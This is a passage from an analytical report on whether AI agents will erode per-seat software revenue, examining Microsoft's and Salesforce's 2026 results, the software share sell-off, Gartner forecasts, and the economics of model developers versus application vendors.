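Revenue from new AI customers may first have to make up for seats that existing customers give up, which wasn't a problem in the move to the cloud. Microsoft also ran its own data centres, so it controlled much of the cost that the cloud added, while a smaller software firm would pay a model developer whose price it can't control.

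Nadella's best evidence is from software development, where AI assistants became a large business within about a year. Dylan Patel used the same market to show the danger to Microsoft. By his estimates, the annualised revenue of coding assistants rose from about $500 million at the end of 2024 to between $5 billion and $6 billion a year later. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot earned nearly all of the early revenue, but by late 2025 Microsoft's share had fallen below a quarter, because its revenue from coding assistants had roughly doubled, to around $1 billion, while the market grew about tenfold.

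A software firm can lose market share and still grow if its market expands enough. If a market grows tenfold, a firm that held all of it needs only a tenth of the larger market to keep the same revenue. Nadella pointed out that Microsoft has a smaller share of cloud computing than it had of server computing, but its cloud business is far bigger. This works only if the firm keeps a reasonable share, and newer companies took most of the growth in coding assistants. Goldman Sachs estimates that American software spending could nearly triple to $2.8 trillion by 2037, as TechSpot reports, but a great deal of that money could go to companies that barely exist today.

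### Which products are most exposed?

Crawford and colleagues, consultants at Bain, sort software by how far AI can automate the user's work and how easily an outsider's agent can take over the workflow. Taking over is easier when the steps are standard across companies and visible from outside, and harder when the work depends on private data, certification or rules that are expensive to copy. I have arranged their examples by these two properties.

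| | Hard for outside agents to take over | Easy for outside agents to take over |
|---|---|---|
| People still do much of the work | Procore's project cost accounting; Medidata's assignment of patients in clinical trials | HubSpot's list building; Monday.com's task boards |
| AI can do most of the work | Guidewire's decisions on insurance claims; Cursor's code editor | Intercom's first-line support; Tipalti's invoice processing; ADP's approval of working hours |

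The products on the right are the most exposed. Many are interfaces where a person manually moves a card, builds a list, matches an invoice or clicks "approve". An agent can do the same through the product's API, the channel programs use to exchange data, so the person no longer needs to log in. In April 2026, Gartner similarly predicted that disruption would come first in work with many approvals and tight timing.

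Agents could do most of a claims handler's work, so vendors of claims software are at serious risk of losing seats. Yet Crawford and colleagues count claims software among the best opportunities for growth. The vendor has the data and the rules, so it can build the agent itself and charge for each settled claim. Whether it gains overall depends on making that switch before its customers shrink their claims departments.

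Systems of record are the least exposed to replacement. A payroll system holds years of history, controls who may see it, and applies tax and employment rules, all of which would have to be moved without a mistake to replace it. An agent that pays people still has to read and update those records. Crawford and colleagues advise vendors to protect this position by making every outside agent pass through the system's own checks. They also expect an industry-wide standard to define terms such as "invoice" so that different companies' agents can work together. They think a vendor that sets the standard could earn money even when someone else's agent does the work, while one that misses the chance could become a "silent back end" as others take the profit.

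A payroll vendor whose software is hard to replace may be safe from agents that bypass it and still lose revenue when its customers need fewer staff. Workday's subscriptions depend partly on how many people its customers employ. If the company in the example used such a system, it would keep it after cutting 4,000 jobs but would expect to pay for 6,000 people instead of 10,000.

### Gartner's $234 billion

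The most quoted estimate of the total at risk comes from Gartner, which forecast in July 2026 that agentic arbitrage would expose up to $234 billion of spending on enterprise applications between then and 2030. Gartner said this would be roughly 20% of spending on enterprise software-as-a-service applications by 2030.

Gartner doesn't make clear whether the $234 billion is for 2030 alone or for the whole period. If it is for 2030 alone, the total market would be about $1.17 trillion that year. If it covers the whole period, it averages around $50 billion a year, a much smaller threat. The estimate also covers only agents that reduce people's need to use applications, so it doesn't measure what vendors would lose if their customers employed fewer people.

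Exposed revenue is not necessarily lost. Gartner's analysts expect established firms to keep some of it as their own agents replace their older products, and new companies to take some of the rest. Channel Dive reports that Gartner still expects software spending to grow by roughly 12% through 2030. In an earlier best-case projection, Gartner (2025) estimated that agents would bring in about 30% of enterprise application revenue by 2035, or more than $450 billion. Gartner sells advice to software firms on how to respond to AI, so it benefits when they take both the threat and the opportunity seriously.

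## Have software firms lost revenue so far?

Microsoft and Salesforce were both still growing in the autumn of 2026, and neither had reported a fall in seats. But American software shares had lost a third of their value between October 2025 and April 2026.

A software firm's share price can fall while its revenue rises. The price depends on what investors expect the firm to earn over decades, while most of this quarter's revenue comes from contracts that customers signed as long as three years ago. Investors may be expecting a loss that never comes, but revenue can also keep rising after customers have decided to buy less.

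### The sell-off

The S&P 500 software and services index peaked at the end of October 2025 and had fallen more than 33% by April 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量*, 2026). The best-known losses came in early February, after Anthropic released tools that automate legal, sales and marketing tasks (Semafor, *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears*, 2026). On 3 February, shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell about 7%, Atlassian about 8% and the tax-software firm Intuit 11% (The Star, *Wall St ends down as traders fret about AI disruption*, 2026). Stock-market losses that week totalled about $1 trillion, some of it outside software, according to *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026).

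Anthropic's tools can't fully explain the fall in Salesforce's shares. The shares had lost about 45% in twelve months, according to WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026), but Anthropic's Cowork agent had been available to some subscribers only since mid-January.

Later in February, Citrini Research moved the market with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which AI pushes unemployment to 10.2%. On 23 February the software index touched a ten-month low, and IBM's shares had their worst day in more than 25 years after Anthropic said its coding agent could modernise a programming language that runs on IBM systems. The next day Anthropic announced tools it was developing with software firms, and the index rose 1.4%. Anthropic's announcements had helped push software shares down and then up within two days, before any of the products could have changed a software firm's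 revenue.

The software index recovered while firms reported their first-quarter results, fell, and recovered again during second-quarter reports. In late August, Salesforce's shares rose by as much as 14% in after-hours trading. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Yicai, OpenAI's examples of what Astra could do included updating customer records, which many people use Salesforce for. On 8 September, ServiceNow fell 5%, Salesforce and Intuit about 4%, and the software index 1.4%. Reuters' *S&P 500 falls as AI worries hit software makers* (2026) attributed the software losses to Astra, but investors were also worried about fighting in the Middle East and a possible interest rate rise.

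Economists separate such influences with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with what they would expect given the rest of the market. A crude version suggests that investors singled out software early in the year. By 6 February, a software index that S&P Global follows was down more than 20% for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat.

That doesn't show which danger investors had in mind. *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead*, an essay from Forrester, which advises software buyers, lists four fears behind the sell-off. Investors feared that companies would get their agents from someone else, that charging per seat would become obsolete, that start-ups could use AI to copy complex products cheaply, and that customers were tired of managing hundreds of separate applications. Only the second is the seat argument. Despite its title, the essay calls talk of the death of SaaS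 overstated.

A fall of a third is also consistent with investors expecting revenue to keep growing. In a standard valuation formula, a firm whose profits grow at a constant rate *g* is worth next year's profit divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the return investors require. If *r* is 9% and *g* is 5%, the firm is worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors cut their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth 16.7 times next year's profit, a third less.

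### Microsoft's Office business

Microsoft's revenue rose 19% to $92.3 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Azure revenue grew 48%. Revenue from Microsoft 365 commercial cloud, which is mostly Office subscriptions for organisations, grew 17%, or 18% after adjusting for a one-off benefit a year earlier.

*Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats. In December 2025, Rajesh Jha gave a figure of more than 400 million. That figure is too rough to calculate growth from, but there is no sign here that Office is losing seats overall.

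Revenue can also grow because each seat brings in more money. If seats grew 6%, for example, revenue per seat would have to grow about 10% for total revenue to grow 17%. Microsoft can increase revenue per seat by raising prices, as it did in July 2026, when it raised the list price of its E5 bundle from $57 to $60 a month. It can also sell Copilot as an extra, or sell the $99 E7 bundle, which had millions of paid seats by October, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

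In the earlier example, a customer that moves from E5 to E7 can cut two-fifths of its seats and still pay almost as much, so upgrades to E7 could keep a large loss of seats from showing up in revenue.

Azure's growth could hide a larger fall in Microsoft's other revenue. TechCrunch put Azure's quarterly revenue at $33.2 billion, although Redmond magazine could not find the figure in any Microsoft statement. If the figure is right, Azure brought in about $10.8 billion more than a year earlier, nearly three-quarters of the increase in Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft's backlog of signed commercial contracts rose 73% to $677 billion, but it is poor evidence about Office because it also includes commitments to buy cloud computing.

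Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences on new computers and from devices did fall, by 22%. The end of support for Windows 10 in October 2025 is a more ordinary explanation for this than companies needing fewer computers because they have fewer office workers. It had pushed many customers to replace their machines around the time of the earlier quarter.

### Salesforce without its acquisition

Salesforce is a better test, because it doesn't rent out cloud computing to other people's agents. Its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $11.63 billion, up 13%. That revenue included $470 million from Informatica, a data-management company it had bought, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Salesforce completed the purchase just after the same quarter of 2025 ended, so the 2025 figure includes nothing from Informatica.

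Without Informatica, Salesforce's revenue grew about 9%, the same rate it reported a year earlier (Salesforce, 2025). Growth without acquisitions was probably slightly lower, because Salesforce also completed the $3.6 billion purchase of a customer-service start-up during the quarter.

| Salesforce, quarter to October | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.26bn | $11.63bn | +13% |
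| Revenue without Informatica | $10.26bn | $11.16bn | +9% |
| Contracted revenue due within 12 months | $29.4bn | $33.6bn | +14% |
| Contracted revenue due later | $30.1bn | $31.7bn | +5% |

Salesforce also forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% after hours. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that analysts had hoped for more. Much of the drop from 13% occurs because Informatica will be in both years' figures from the next quarter, so it will no longer add to growth.

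Contracted revenue is more worrying. Salesforce expects the amount due within 12 months to grow 9% next quarter, compared with 11% a year ago, when the figure did not include Informatica. Revenue due after the first year, shown in the last row of the table, grew by only about 5%, even with Informatica's contracts included. It ought to have been helped by longer contracts, which Benioff told analysts Salesforce had signed "across all segments". Some of the weakness may be timing, since the amount left on a contract shrinks every month until the customer renews, and the longer contracts may be recent.

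Some of the 9% growth also came from higher prices. Salesforce raised the list prices of its main business editions by an average of 6% in August 2025. If a third of its customers renew each year and the increase applies only at renewal, it would add about two percentage points to annual growth. Discounts could reduce that, but Salesforce has also been persuading customers to upgrade to premium editions.

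Profits don't yet show the squeeze from inference costs that the seat argument implies. Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%. Its free cash flow fell by a third, but cash flow in a single quarter depends heavily on when customers pay.

Other software firms were growing faster in the summer. Yicai reports that SAP's cloud revenue rose 22% in the second quarter and that product revenue at Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, rose 37% in its latest quarter. Snowflake mostly charges customers for what they consume, so it earns more when agents query more data, even if it gains no users. It is also about an eighth of Salesforce's size, and smaller firms usually find it easier to grow quickly.

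### How much of the AI income is new?

Salesforce has responded to the fear of seat loss with Agentforce, its platform for agents. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, reached $1.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026, up 205% from a year earlier, and more than $1.5 billion in the next quarter. That $1.5 billion is about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year.

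Agentforce grew 205% to $1.2 billion, adding about $800 million in a year. If all of that was new money for Salesforce, it accounted for about two of the company's nine percentage points of underlying growth.

The reported AI revenue probably wasn't all additional. Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year for seats. At renewal it drops $200,000 worth of seats and buys $250,000 of credits for agents. The vendor can truthfully report $250,000 of new AI revenue, but the customer is paying only $50,000 more. The same thing happens without any seat loss if the vendor raises the price of a bundle, adds an agent to it and counts part of the price as AI revenue. Recurring revenue for a new product includes any money that moved from an old one, so only total revenue shows whether customers are spending more.

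Acquisitions can also inflate these figures. Salesforce often reports Agentforce together with Data 360, its product for combining customer data. The pair had nearly $1.4 billion in recurring revenue in December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025), and nearly $3.9 billion by July 2026. Agentforce accounted for $1.5 billion of the July total. The remainder, about $2.4 billion, was more than the two products' combined revenue in December. Some of the increase probably came from the acquisition of Informatica, which sells similar products to Data 360.

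Outsiders can no longer track Agentforce's revenue separately, because Salesforce's December results give no figure for it (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). The results instead give the number of tasks that Salesforce's AI completed, 7.2 billion in the quarter, up from 4 billion. Salesforce had originally reported 3.2 billion for the earlier quarter, so it evidently changed what it counts.

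Agentforce revenue was rising when Salesforce last published it, and the lack of newer figures doesn't mean it has since fallen. Faisal reports that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in the licences customers already buy, which makes revenue from agents hard to separate. But if that is why Salesforce stopped publishing the figure, Agentforce is less able to make up for lost seats, because revenue from an agent included in a person's licence disappears when the customer gives up the licence.

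Salesforce (2026) also began to report its revenue under two headings, one of which, "Agentforce Apps", includes its ordinary sales and service programs. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*, confirmed that the company removed "Agentforce" from the names of some of those programs in September. A reader who took "Agentforce Apps" to mean revenue from agents would overestimate agent revenue many times over.

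The quarter to July offers better evidence of demand. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) reports that half of Salesforce's AI bookings came from customers buying more credits, and that these sales took less time than the first ones. Customers who buy more have presumably found some use for the product. However, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* describes a report in which customers doubted whether their data and organisations were ready for agents.

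Microsoft is also selective about what it publishes. Nadella said that the number of Copilot customers paying for extra usage had grown more than 75% in the quarter, daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year, and customers with over 50,000 Copilot seats had increased more than eightfold. He gave no new total for Copilot users and no dollar figure for usage. If the usage business is small, even 75% growth in a quarter may add little to Microsoft's $92 billion in quarterly revenue. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expects office customers to adopt usage pricing more slowly than programmers did.

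### Looking for lost seats

The most direct evidence would be named customers dropping licences because agents did the work. Companies seldom publish what they pay for software, let alone how many licences they drop, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

Some customers have cut staff sharply. Block, a payments company, announced in late February that it would eliminate more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. Its shares jumped 17.5%, according to a market report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. On the same day, Salesforce's shares fell 4% and a fund that tracks software companies fell 2.5%.

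Block closely resembles the hypothetical company in the previous section, whose job cuts cost its software vendor $1.44 million a year. At that rate, about 320 customers would have to make cuts like Block's before a large vendor such as Salesforce lost 1% of its annual revenue.

Klarna is the best-known case of a customer that dropped an application. Its chief executive said in 2024 that it had stopped using Salesforce, and many people concluded that AI had replaced the software. He corrected them in 2025, saying that Klarna had gathered its data into a system of its own and had not replaced its software with a language model.

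Vendors may lose sales to AI mainly because customers buy fewer new seats. The companies Anthropic interviewed were mostly hiring less, not dismissing people, so their vendors would see slower growth but no cancellations. The lost revenue is still small. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million American white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute estimated, and each of those workers would have had a $60-a-month E5 seat, Microsoft would be missing about $1.1 billion a year, or 0.3% of its revenue at the current rate.

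So we wouldn't expect to find much seat loss in the accounts yet, even if agents do reduce seats in the long run. Benioff called the seats that customers buy for their staff "durable" in December, and in August he reported nearly the lowest attrition (the rate at which existing business is lost) in Salesforce's history. Both statements are consistent with agents never reducing seats or having only begun to reduce them.

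Some current demand may also be unusual because it comes from AI companies that are growing very fast and need software for their own sales teams. Nine of the ten leading AI companies had more than quintupled their spending with Salesforce in a year. This is good evidence that model developers don't regard their agents as a replacement for Salesforce, but weak evidence of what an insurer with falling staff numbers would spend.

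### How long contracts hide a decline

Multi-year contracts delay the effect of falling demand on a vendor's revenue. Suppose a vendor's customers all have three-year contracts, with renewals spread evenly over time, and must wait until renewal to drop unneeded seats. Agents then start to reduce the number of people who need the software by 5% a year, while the vendor raises its price by 4% a year for every customer.

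| Years since the decline began | People who need the software | Seats paid for | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 99 | 103 |
| 2 | 90 | 97 | 105 |
| 3 | 86 | 93 | 104 |

After a year, customers need 5% fewer seats, but the vendor has lost less than 1% of its seats and its revenue has grown 3%. Revenue doesn't begin to fall until the third year, when customers already need 14% fewer seats. New customers or a more expensive bundle would hide the decline in demand for longer.

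Revenue growth slows well before revenue falls. In this example, price rises alone would produce 4% growth a year, so anyone who knows about them can tell from growth of 3% and then 1% that the vendor is losing seats. This is why revenue per seat matters so much, and why a total seat count, such as Microsoft's 470 million, is more useful than most of the figures software firms choose to highlight.

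Longer contracts further delay any evidence of lost revenue. Salesforce's customers may be signing for more years because they are confident that they will need the software, or because Salesforce is offering good terms to those who commit before they know how many people they will need. Its attrition rate would look low either way, because customers can't leave in the middle of a contract.

### A mistaken panic or a slow start?

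In *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, published in Fortune, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Stephen Henriques (2026) argued that investors had driven down the shares of some of the companies that most clearly benefit from AI. They estimated that fear of AI had removed about $2 trillion from the value of software companies over the previous year. In their view, critics had mistaken software for the commodity, when AI models are the product that customers can swap. An agent working on a sale still needs the customer's history, contracts and past complaints, which many large companies keep in Salesforce. They argued that this data becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper.

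This is a good reply to the fear that agents will replace Salesforce, but a much weaker reply to the seat argument, since a company can keep all its data in Salesforce and buy seats for half as many salespeople. The essay's other two examples, the travel company Booking and IBM, don't answer the seat argument either, because neither depends mainly on selling office software by the seat. Henriques and his co-authors accept that many software firms look vulnerable to agents.

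They also relied on Agentforce's rise from $100 million to $1.5 billion in recurring revenue within 18 months. That growth was impressive, but such a figure can include spending that customers moved from seat licenses, and Salesforce stopped publishing it a few months later.

The opposite reading is that the decline has begun but does not show in the accounts. Excluding Informatica, Salesforce is growing no faster than a year ago, despite higher prices and a popular new product. Its contracted revenue is growing more slowly. It has also announced two more acquisitions, together worth over $8 billion, which will add to reported growth once complete. Yicai suggested in September that growth in AI products was making up for swings in Salesforce's revenue from traditional licences.

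But Salesforce's growth had slowed to 9% before agents could do much office work, and a company with $46 billion in annual revenue would struggle to grow quickly anyway. In the quarter to July, its net new orders grew at their fastest rate in four years. That is hard to explain if customers were already cutting large numbers of seats, although the orders also include AI credits.

The evidence for 2026 supports the optimists' view slightly better. Microsoft reports no loss of seats, Salesforce is growing as fast as it did a year ago, and employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was still rising in the middle of the year. The evidence supports their view of later years much less, because a customer that signed a three-year contract in the autumn of 2025 did so before the agents that alarmed investors in 2026 existed, and won't have to decide how many seats to renew until the autumn of 2028.

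## Do software firms want something different from model developers?

A software firm that sells an agent may lose some of the income it earns by selling seats to the people whose work the agent does, while a newcomer has no such income to lose. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed more generally that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm entering the market would, because part of what the monopolist earns from it only replaces profit it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect.

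### Competing with your own seats

The vendor in the earlier example loses about $1.15 million a year in gross profit when its customer cuts 4,000 jobs. Suppose the vendor could have sold the customer the agent that did the work, earning $1.0 million a year in profit. If no other firm can build such an agent, launching it leaves the vendor $150,000 a year worse off, so it holds back. A newcomer would launch the same agent because it would be $1.0 million a year better off.

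If the vendor expects the newcomer to launch, it will lose the seats whatever it does and can only decide whether to compete for the agent income. If the two firms would split that income equally, the vendor's yearly profit changes as follows.

| | Newcomer stays out | Newcomer launches |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor holds back | no change | −$1.15m |
| Vendor launches | −$0.15m | −$0.65m |

When the vendor faces a rival, it is half a million dollars better off launching an agent than not launching one. It still makes less money than it did before agents, which may be why software firms sell agents energetically while also worrying about them.

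The table is based on the newcomer reaching every customer without the vendor's help. It may not, because large companies hesitate to let a young firm's agent into their accounts. Suppose the newcomer alone would replace only some of the 4,000 seats, while a launch by the trusted vendor would persuade the customer to replace them all. Launching would still cost the vendor $0.65 million, but waiting would cost it less than $1.15 million. The vendor does better by waiting if it expects the newcomer to replace less than about 57% of the seats. It can also try to keep that share down, for example by charging outside agents for access to its data or limiting what they can do there.

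Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Mitsuru Igami studied hard disk drive makers during the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Established makers could innovate at lower cost than newcomers and had good reasons to enter the new market first, yet they were slower to make the new drives. Igami estimated that their reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explained more than half of the gap.

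Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion from Arrow in their 1982 paper, *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. They asked whether a monopolist or a newcomer would pay more for a patent on a new product. In the example, a newcomer would pay up to $1.0 million a year for the exclusive right to sell the agent. The vendor would pay up to $1.15 million, because it would lose that much if the newcomer got the right. The vendor therefore wins the auction, and may then keep the agent off the market.

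This works only if someone can buy the exclusive right. Microsoft came closest, with a licence to OpenAI's technology that was exclusive until April 2026, but OpenAI sold ChatGPT to Microsoft's customers during that period. Anthropic, Google and others sell comparable models to anyone. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that an incumbent invests less than its challengers when nobody can be sure who will invent something first and the invention is important enough to displace the old product. Agents seem closer to that case. A software firm can't buy up the alternatives, so it has less reason than Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist to invest early, but plenty of reason to follow quickly once a rival has launched.

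### Cheap models or cheap applications

Software firms and model developers also disagree about prices. An agent needs a model to work out what to do and usually needs applications to do it in. Economists call such products complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other.

Suppose a customer will pay $1 for a finished task, and it costs 30 cents to run the model and 10 cents to run the application, leaving 60 cents of profit to divide. If five developers sell equally good models and the customer's records are all in one application, competition pushes the price of the model down towards 30 cents, and the application firm can keep nearly all of the profit. If one model is far ahead and any of five applications would do, the model developer can keep nearly all of it instead. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, stated the general rule in 2002 that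 smart companies try to turn their products' complements into commodities.

Microsoft's applications business follows the rule closely. GitHub Copilot has an "auto" setting that picks a model for each request so that users needn't choose. In principle, Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel, it could choose among developers' models to find the cheapest way to do a task. At its developer conference in June 2026, Microsoft showed an agent for the dairy company Land O'Lakes that did equally well with a model a hundredth of the size. "Why would I not use that?" Nadella asked Stratechery. On an earnings call that spring, Microsoft told investors that it was building on OpenAI's technology to lower its own costs, and that its own transcription model was showing early signs of getting 67% more work out of each chip.

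Model developers, by contrast, gain when any agent can open many applications and customers can easily swap one for another. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a free standard that lets any model use any application that supports it. Dylan Patel said in the Nadella interview that developers are also training models to move companies' data from old systems to new ones. Migration is one of the main costs of leaving a software supplier, so a model that does it well makes applications easier to replace. Patel cautioned against reading too much into this, noting that sales of mainframes, which people expected companies to abandon, have grown for two decades.

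A software firm and a model developer would fight over the 60 cents even if both sold tools that only help workers and no one lost a job.

### Who takes the margin?

As an earlier section described, Nadella answered the worry that model developers will take all the profit by saying that their models may become interchangeable. In the same interview, he also said that a model developer may suffer a "winner's curse". The term comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Nadella used it loosely, for a company that does the hard work of building a leading model and is then "one copy away" from seeing it become a commodity.

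Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the software around the model, which Nadella calls the scaffolding, will stay important. Agents now need a lot of it to supply the right data and make up for the model's uneven abilities. But Patel expects models that work for days by themselves and use a computer as well as a person does. Such an agent could read the formulas in a spreadsheet, or move a company's files from Office to a competing product, without special help from Microsoft. The model developer could charge thousands of dollars for what would amount to a co-worker, and the scaffolding would matter less as models improved.

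Dylan Patel says Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025, even though there were more free Chinese models than ever and OpenAI, Google and xAI had all become competitive. If models were turning into commodities, margins should have shrunk.

Nadella replied that a developer who charges too much gives its customers a reason to switch. He agreed that a model far better than all the others would take everything, but said that competition among several, with a free one as a check, leaves room to build on top of them. He also conceded that better models had probably debunked people's belief a few years ago that they could build a successful company by wrapping a thin program around someone else's model. Microsoft's answer is to put the model deeper inside the product. Nadella said its Excel agent learned to work directly with formulas and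 correct its own mistakes in them, which would be harder for a program working from a picture of the screen.

The margin figures support the Patels, though less than they seem to. Gross margin excludes the cost of training the next model, which a developer has to pay to keep its lead. And the Microsoft segment that includes Office had a gross margin of about 82% in the year to June 2026, so at 60% the developers still kept less of each dollar of revenue than Microsoft did in that segment. In coding, the evidence clearly supports the Patels, as Microsoft's share of AI revenue collapsed while newer companies grew. Programmers could change tools in an afternoon, but a company with fifteen years of staff records in one system can't switch that quickly, and Nadella's argument about data is much stronger there.

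Both may also be wrong that there is a large margin to take. If several developers sell models that can do a whole job without the scaffolding, competition could pass most of the gain to customers, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would make especially large profits from the model or the application.

As a seller of Office, Nadella would like models to become commodities, but Microsoft also sells models, so it has a reason to fear this outcome too. The same Microsoft annual report that describes seat growth lists "commoditization" among the things that could push down the prices of its AI products and hurt its margins.

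### What model developers are trying to build

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity, but the definition compares AGI with human workers. A software firm can normally succeed without its product outperforming the people who use it.

Model developers' plans for selling agents point the same way. The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI was considering agents priced from $2,000 a month for high-earning knowledge workers to $20,000 a month for PhD-level research. These prices make little sense for a tool that only helps workers. Copilot saved workers about 5% of their time in the trial described earlier, which is worth at most about $5,000 a year to the employer of someone earning $100,000. An agent at $2,000 a month costs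 $24,000 a year, so it has to do about a quarter of that person's job to pay for itself. An employer would pay up to roughly the whole salary for a full replacement, about twenty times what the assistant is worth.

But what customers are willing to pay only sets an upper limit on prices, and in other ways the developers look a lot like software firms, because they sell seats. OpenAI said in November 2025 it had sold more than 7 million seats for the workplace versions of ChatGPT, and around that time most of its revenue came from individuals paying a flat monthly fee. A customer that dismisses half its staff may also cancel half its ChatGPT seats.

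Flat fees also give sellers a reason to want customers to use the product less. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren’t killing SaaS*, compares the software business to a gym, whose best customers are often the ones who pay and don't turn up. The incentive is stronger for a model developer, which could lose money if all its flat-fee customers began running agents overnight.

Model developers that charge by use don't directly care whether requests come from a person or a program. A lawyer who argues with a model for two hours may use as much computing as an agent that drafts the contract alone. These developers want more use at a good price, and agents are attractive mainly because they can make far more requests than a person can type.

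Software firms are also the developers' customers, and Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that a developer that tried to own every category of software would have no independent firms left to buy its models. This is partly true, but a developer can decide that owning a category is worth losing a customer. According to Kahn, OpenAI and Anthropic may come to run the software large companies use to create and supervise their agents, a role the established firms also want. He also thinks some customers will choose Claude Cowork over upgrading to Microsoft's or Salesforce's own agents. But Claude still uses those firms' programs as tools, so adopting it isn't yet a reason to cancel them.

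Model developers have a stronger interest in replacing workers than software firms do, mostly because they have fewer seats to lose and could charge a share of the wages their products replace. That difference shrinks as developers sell more seats for products such as ChatGPT.

### Microsoft on every side

Microsoft makes money in nearly all the ways this section has described. This is roughly what would happen to its businesses if agents took over all knowledge work.

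| Business | What it earns from | If agents do all knowledge work |
|---|---|---|
| Office for organisations | Mostly users; roughly $100bn a year | Loses, apart from what agents pay for storage, identity and desktops |
| LinkedIn | Recruiters, advertisers, subscribers; roughly $20bn a year | Loses as companies stop recruiting office staff |
| Azure | Computing that customers use | Gains, if the agents run on Azure |
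| Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Rises in their value | Gains, if those companies win |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | A fixed percentage until 2030, up to a cap | Gains for a few years |
| Microsoft's own models | Use by customers, and lower costs inside Microsoft | Gains, if the models are good enough |

The businesses that would lose still earn more. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's segment containing Office, LinkedIn and its business applications made $83.9 billion of the company's $155.2 billion operating profit, and the segment containing Azure made $57.0 billion. Nadella told Stratechery in June that the infrastructure business was close to earning more gross profit, in dollars, than Microsoft's high-margin businesses. Microsoft's accounts don't quite support that, unless he was counting differently. The Azure segment's gross profit was about $80 billion, up $13.8 billion, while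 the Office segment's was $115 billion, up $16.6 billion.

According to the same accounts, Office seats grew 6% over the year, mainly because of small and medium-sized businesses and "frontline" staff, such as shop and factory workers. Most of the growth therefore came from outside large companies' office staff, the people agents are most likely to replace.

Microsoft as a whole could gain when agents replace an office worker, even if it loses a software licence. A worker with an E5 licence brings in $720 a year at list price, or roughly $430 of profit at the Office segment's operating margin of about 60%. Azure's segment has a margin of about 41%, so it would need around $1,050 a year of extra revenue to earn the same profit. If Azure hosted a quarter of the computing that agents use, the agents doing that worker's job would have to use about $4,200 of computing a year for Microsoft to break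 even, which is about 4% of a $100,000 salary. Agents sold at anything like the prices OpenAI was considering in 2025 would presumably use far more computing than that.

On these figures, Microsoft probably gains if agents are expensive to run and loses if they become very cheap. If a model could do a year of office work for $500 of computing, customers would benefit greatly, but Microsoft would lose a seat and gain about $125 of Azure revenue. The true break-even point is likely to be higher, because the margins are averages for whole segments and Azure has to spend heavily on data centres before it earns anything.

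Microsoft's stake in OpenAI wouldn't by itself make up for a total loss of Office. Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026) puts the stake at about 27% at the end of 2025, after commitments of $13 billion, and later funding may have reduced it. If commercial Office revenue of $100 billion yields $60 billion of operating profit, that is about $49 billion a year after tax. That income, if steady, is worth around $540 billion to investors who require a 9% return. OpenAI's value would have to rise by about $2 trillion for a 27% stake to cover that loss, and by more if Office's profits would otherwise have grown.

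Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, so it has stakes in both of the companies most likely to take its customers. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in a single quarter.

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are now large enough to matter to the whole company. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total, and more than it took in from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from PC Windows licences plus Surface devices. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts revenue from OpenAI for the full year to June at $24.1 billion, around 70% of Microsoft's AI sales. Newsquawk also points out that Microsoft is partly paying itself, because OpenAI uses money raised from investors,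 including Microsoft, to pay for Microsoft's computers.

The link between Microsoft and OpenAI has loosened. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, although they come to Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Nadella expects OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own data centres over time. If they do, the Azure row in the table will get weaker as agents get better at the work in the Office row.

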